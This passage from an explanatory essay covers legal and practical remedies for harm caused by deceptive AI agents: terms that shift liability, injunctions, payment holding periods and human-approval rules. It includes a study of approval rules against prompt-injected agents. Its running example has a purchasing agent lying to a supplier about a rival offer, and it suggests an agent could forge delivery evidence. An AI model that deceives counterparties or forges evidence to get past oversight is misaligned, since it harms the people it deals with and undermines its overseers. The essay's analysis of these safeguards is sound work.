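Other companies use similar language. The terms of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought, make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The software company Sanity's *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) make subscribers responsible for anything they do in reliance on its AI's output.

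These contracts don't bind outsiders, so if the purchasing company had used an agent under terms like Meta's, the supplier could still sue the company, and perhaps the developer. Under those terms, a $320,000 penalty would ultimately fall on the purchasing company, which could add checks or switch to another model but couldn't retrain this one. The developer could retrain it, but would have less financial reason to. National Law Review similarly criticizes Meta's terms for putting the risk on the party with the least insight into how the model behaves. Whether a court would enforce the terms depends on their exact wording, the claim and the applicable law.

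### When later damages will not do

A victim who discovers a deception early may be able to get an *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it. US courts normally refuse one if money can make up for the harm later. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party that wants a preliminary injunction while its case continues must show four things:

- It is likely to win the case.
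- It is likely to suffer *irreparable harm* without the order.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours the order.
- The order is in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable when a later award of damages can't adequately make up for it. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court found that a dismissed government employee's temporary loss of income fell far short of this standard. The supplier's loss from the discount would probably fall short too, because a court can calculate it and order the company to repay it. The harm would be irreparable if the agent had lied to get the supplier's secret designs and was about to send them to a competitor, because no payment could make the designs secret again.

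Under the test, courts consider whether money would be an adequate remedy, but a victim may be unable to ensure that the defendant will still have the money. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal courts can't freeze a defendant's assets just to protect a future award of damages. There are exceptions, such as when a victim claims a right to particular property, and English courts have broader powers to freeze assets. Still, a supplier that expected the purchasing company to be insolvent by the time of judgment could struggle to collect its damages.

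Florida's attorney general has filed a lawsuit seeking a much broader order, a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Dickinson Wright. Such an order could prevent future harm, but it wouldn't take back anything a deceiver had already gained.

A contract can remove the right to a court order in advance. OpenAI revised the terms of its ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November 2026. According to an unnamed lawyer quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, businesses now give up the right to a court order stopping OpenAI from using certain customer data, though they can still sue for damages. Damages are the weaker remedy if the data has already spread.

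A party that obtains a preliminary injunction in federal court generally has to post security, which can compensate the other side for the delay if the order turns out to be wrong.

### Keeping gains provisional

A victim can seek an injunction only after learning of the danger, but a holding period applies before anyone suspects a lie. Companies and governments can build holding periods into ordinary transactions. Who bears the burden depends on the method.

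| Method | How it extends the reversal window | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A neutral party holds the money until the buyer confirms that the seller has met the agreed conditions | The seller, who waits for payment; both sides may share the fee |
| Cooling-off right | The buyer can cancel within a set time without giving a reason | The seller, who may have to take back opened goods, and other customers through higher prices |
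| Delayed payment | The bank waits before sending the money | The recipient, and a payer whose purchase depends on speed |
| Provisional decision | A permit or rule takes effect only after further checks | Honest applicants, or the people a new rule would protect |
| Expiring permission | The agent's wider access ends unless someone renews it | The operator, whose staff have to review it |
| Human approval | The agent stops before an irreversible act until a person agrees | The operator's staff, and anyone waiting for the agent |

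European Union law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases. If the seller fails to tell them about this right, the law extends the period by up to 12 months, so a seller gains nothing by hiding it. The purchasing company's supplier would have no such right, because the law covers only consumers.

Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank has to cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay, so the party that decides to wait bears part of the cost. Because the hold requires suspicion, most honest payments go through at normal speed, but so do payments based on a lie that raises no suspicion.

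Expiring permissions could have limited the purchasing agent's later gains. If its higher spending limit had lapsed after 30 days, the company would have had to review the agent's record before day 40. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner, takes a similar approach to shopping agents. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the bill covers agents whose authority is documented, limited in scope and revocable.

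An invented example can show how long a holding period should last. A platform handles 1,000 payments of $10,000 each, and 1% of them are based on a lie. As in the residual-gain model, people eventually discover 90% of the lies, after an average of 10 days. They can recover the money only while the platform still holds it. Waiting costs each recipient the equivalent of 10% interest a year, or about $2.74 a day.

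| Holding period | Money recovered | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $23,300 | $8,200 | $15,100 |
| 12 days | $62,900 | $32,900 | $30,000 |
| 30 days | $85,500 | $82,200 | $3,300 |

The best holding period here is about 12 days. If only one payment in 1,000 were based on a lie, any holding period would cost more than it saved.

Even the best holding period is hard on honest users, who receive 990 of the 1,000 payments and bear 99% of the cost of waiting, while the benefit goes to the few people who are deceived. The burden can also be greater than the interest lost on the delayed money. A small supplier that can't pay its staff for 12 days might lose them, whereas the same delay would barely affect a large competitor. The platform could reduce this unfairness by releasing the money early when the recipient supplies evidence, such as a signed delivery note, though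 a capable agent might forge one.

A holding period also works only if outsiders know that the gain is provisional. If the supplier tells the other buyer that its capacity is taken, that buyer may sign with another supplier during the hold. To keep that sale possible, the supplier would have to ask the other buyer to wait, and the delay would then burden that buyer too.

### The burden of human approval

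Anthropic's updated usage policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that in high-risk uses in health, law and finance, the person overseeing the model must have authority to review and change its recommendations.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often approval would interrupt ordinary work by replaying the logs of 1,209 harmless runs and counting each point at which a given rule would have made the agent stop and ask permission. They also looked at 29 runs in which an attacker's hidden instructions, rather than any deception by the agent, had led the agent to take an identifiable harmful action.

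| When the rule asks | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions it would have asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Based on reversibility and on what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The reversibility rule didn't reduce the burden, since it produced nine more requests than the simple read/write rule. Both rules would have interrupted the agent about 1.6 times per run, or at more than one in five of its actions. Saving copies of private files beforehand removed only one request. The reversibility rule covered 11 more of the harmful actions, but only by treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak.

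These are projections from replayed logs of one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not results from live use. The replay continued after each request, although a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next. The replay also doesn't show how long people would take to answer requests or how often they would be right.

*Approval fatigue* means that people who face too many approval requests start approving them without reading them. At the rate in the replay, a company with 1,000 agent runs a day would receive about 1,575 requests, which would take about 13 hours to answer at 30 seconds each. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports a similar concern from Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that studies AI models. Painter told senators that agents often act too fast and too often for detailed human supervision,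 so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

Asking less often could help, but it also leaves more actions unchecked. In the replay, a perfectly attentive person who saw only the high-severity requests could have refused nine of the 29 harmful actions. Someone who saw all the requests under the reversibility rule would have done as well by refusing 31% of the harmful ones. The reversibility rule is therefore better unless fatigue makes people miss more than about two thirds of the harmful actions.

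For deception, the content of approval requests matters as much as their number. An employee who saw the purchasing agent's email before it went out would probably have approved it, unless the request also included a warning that the agent's records contained no rival offer.
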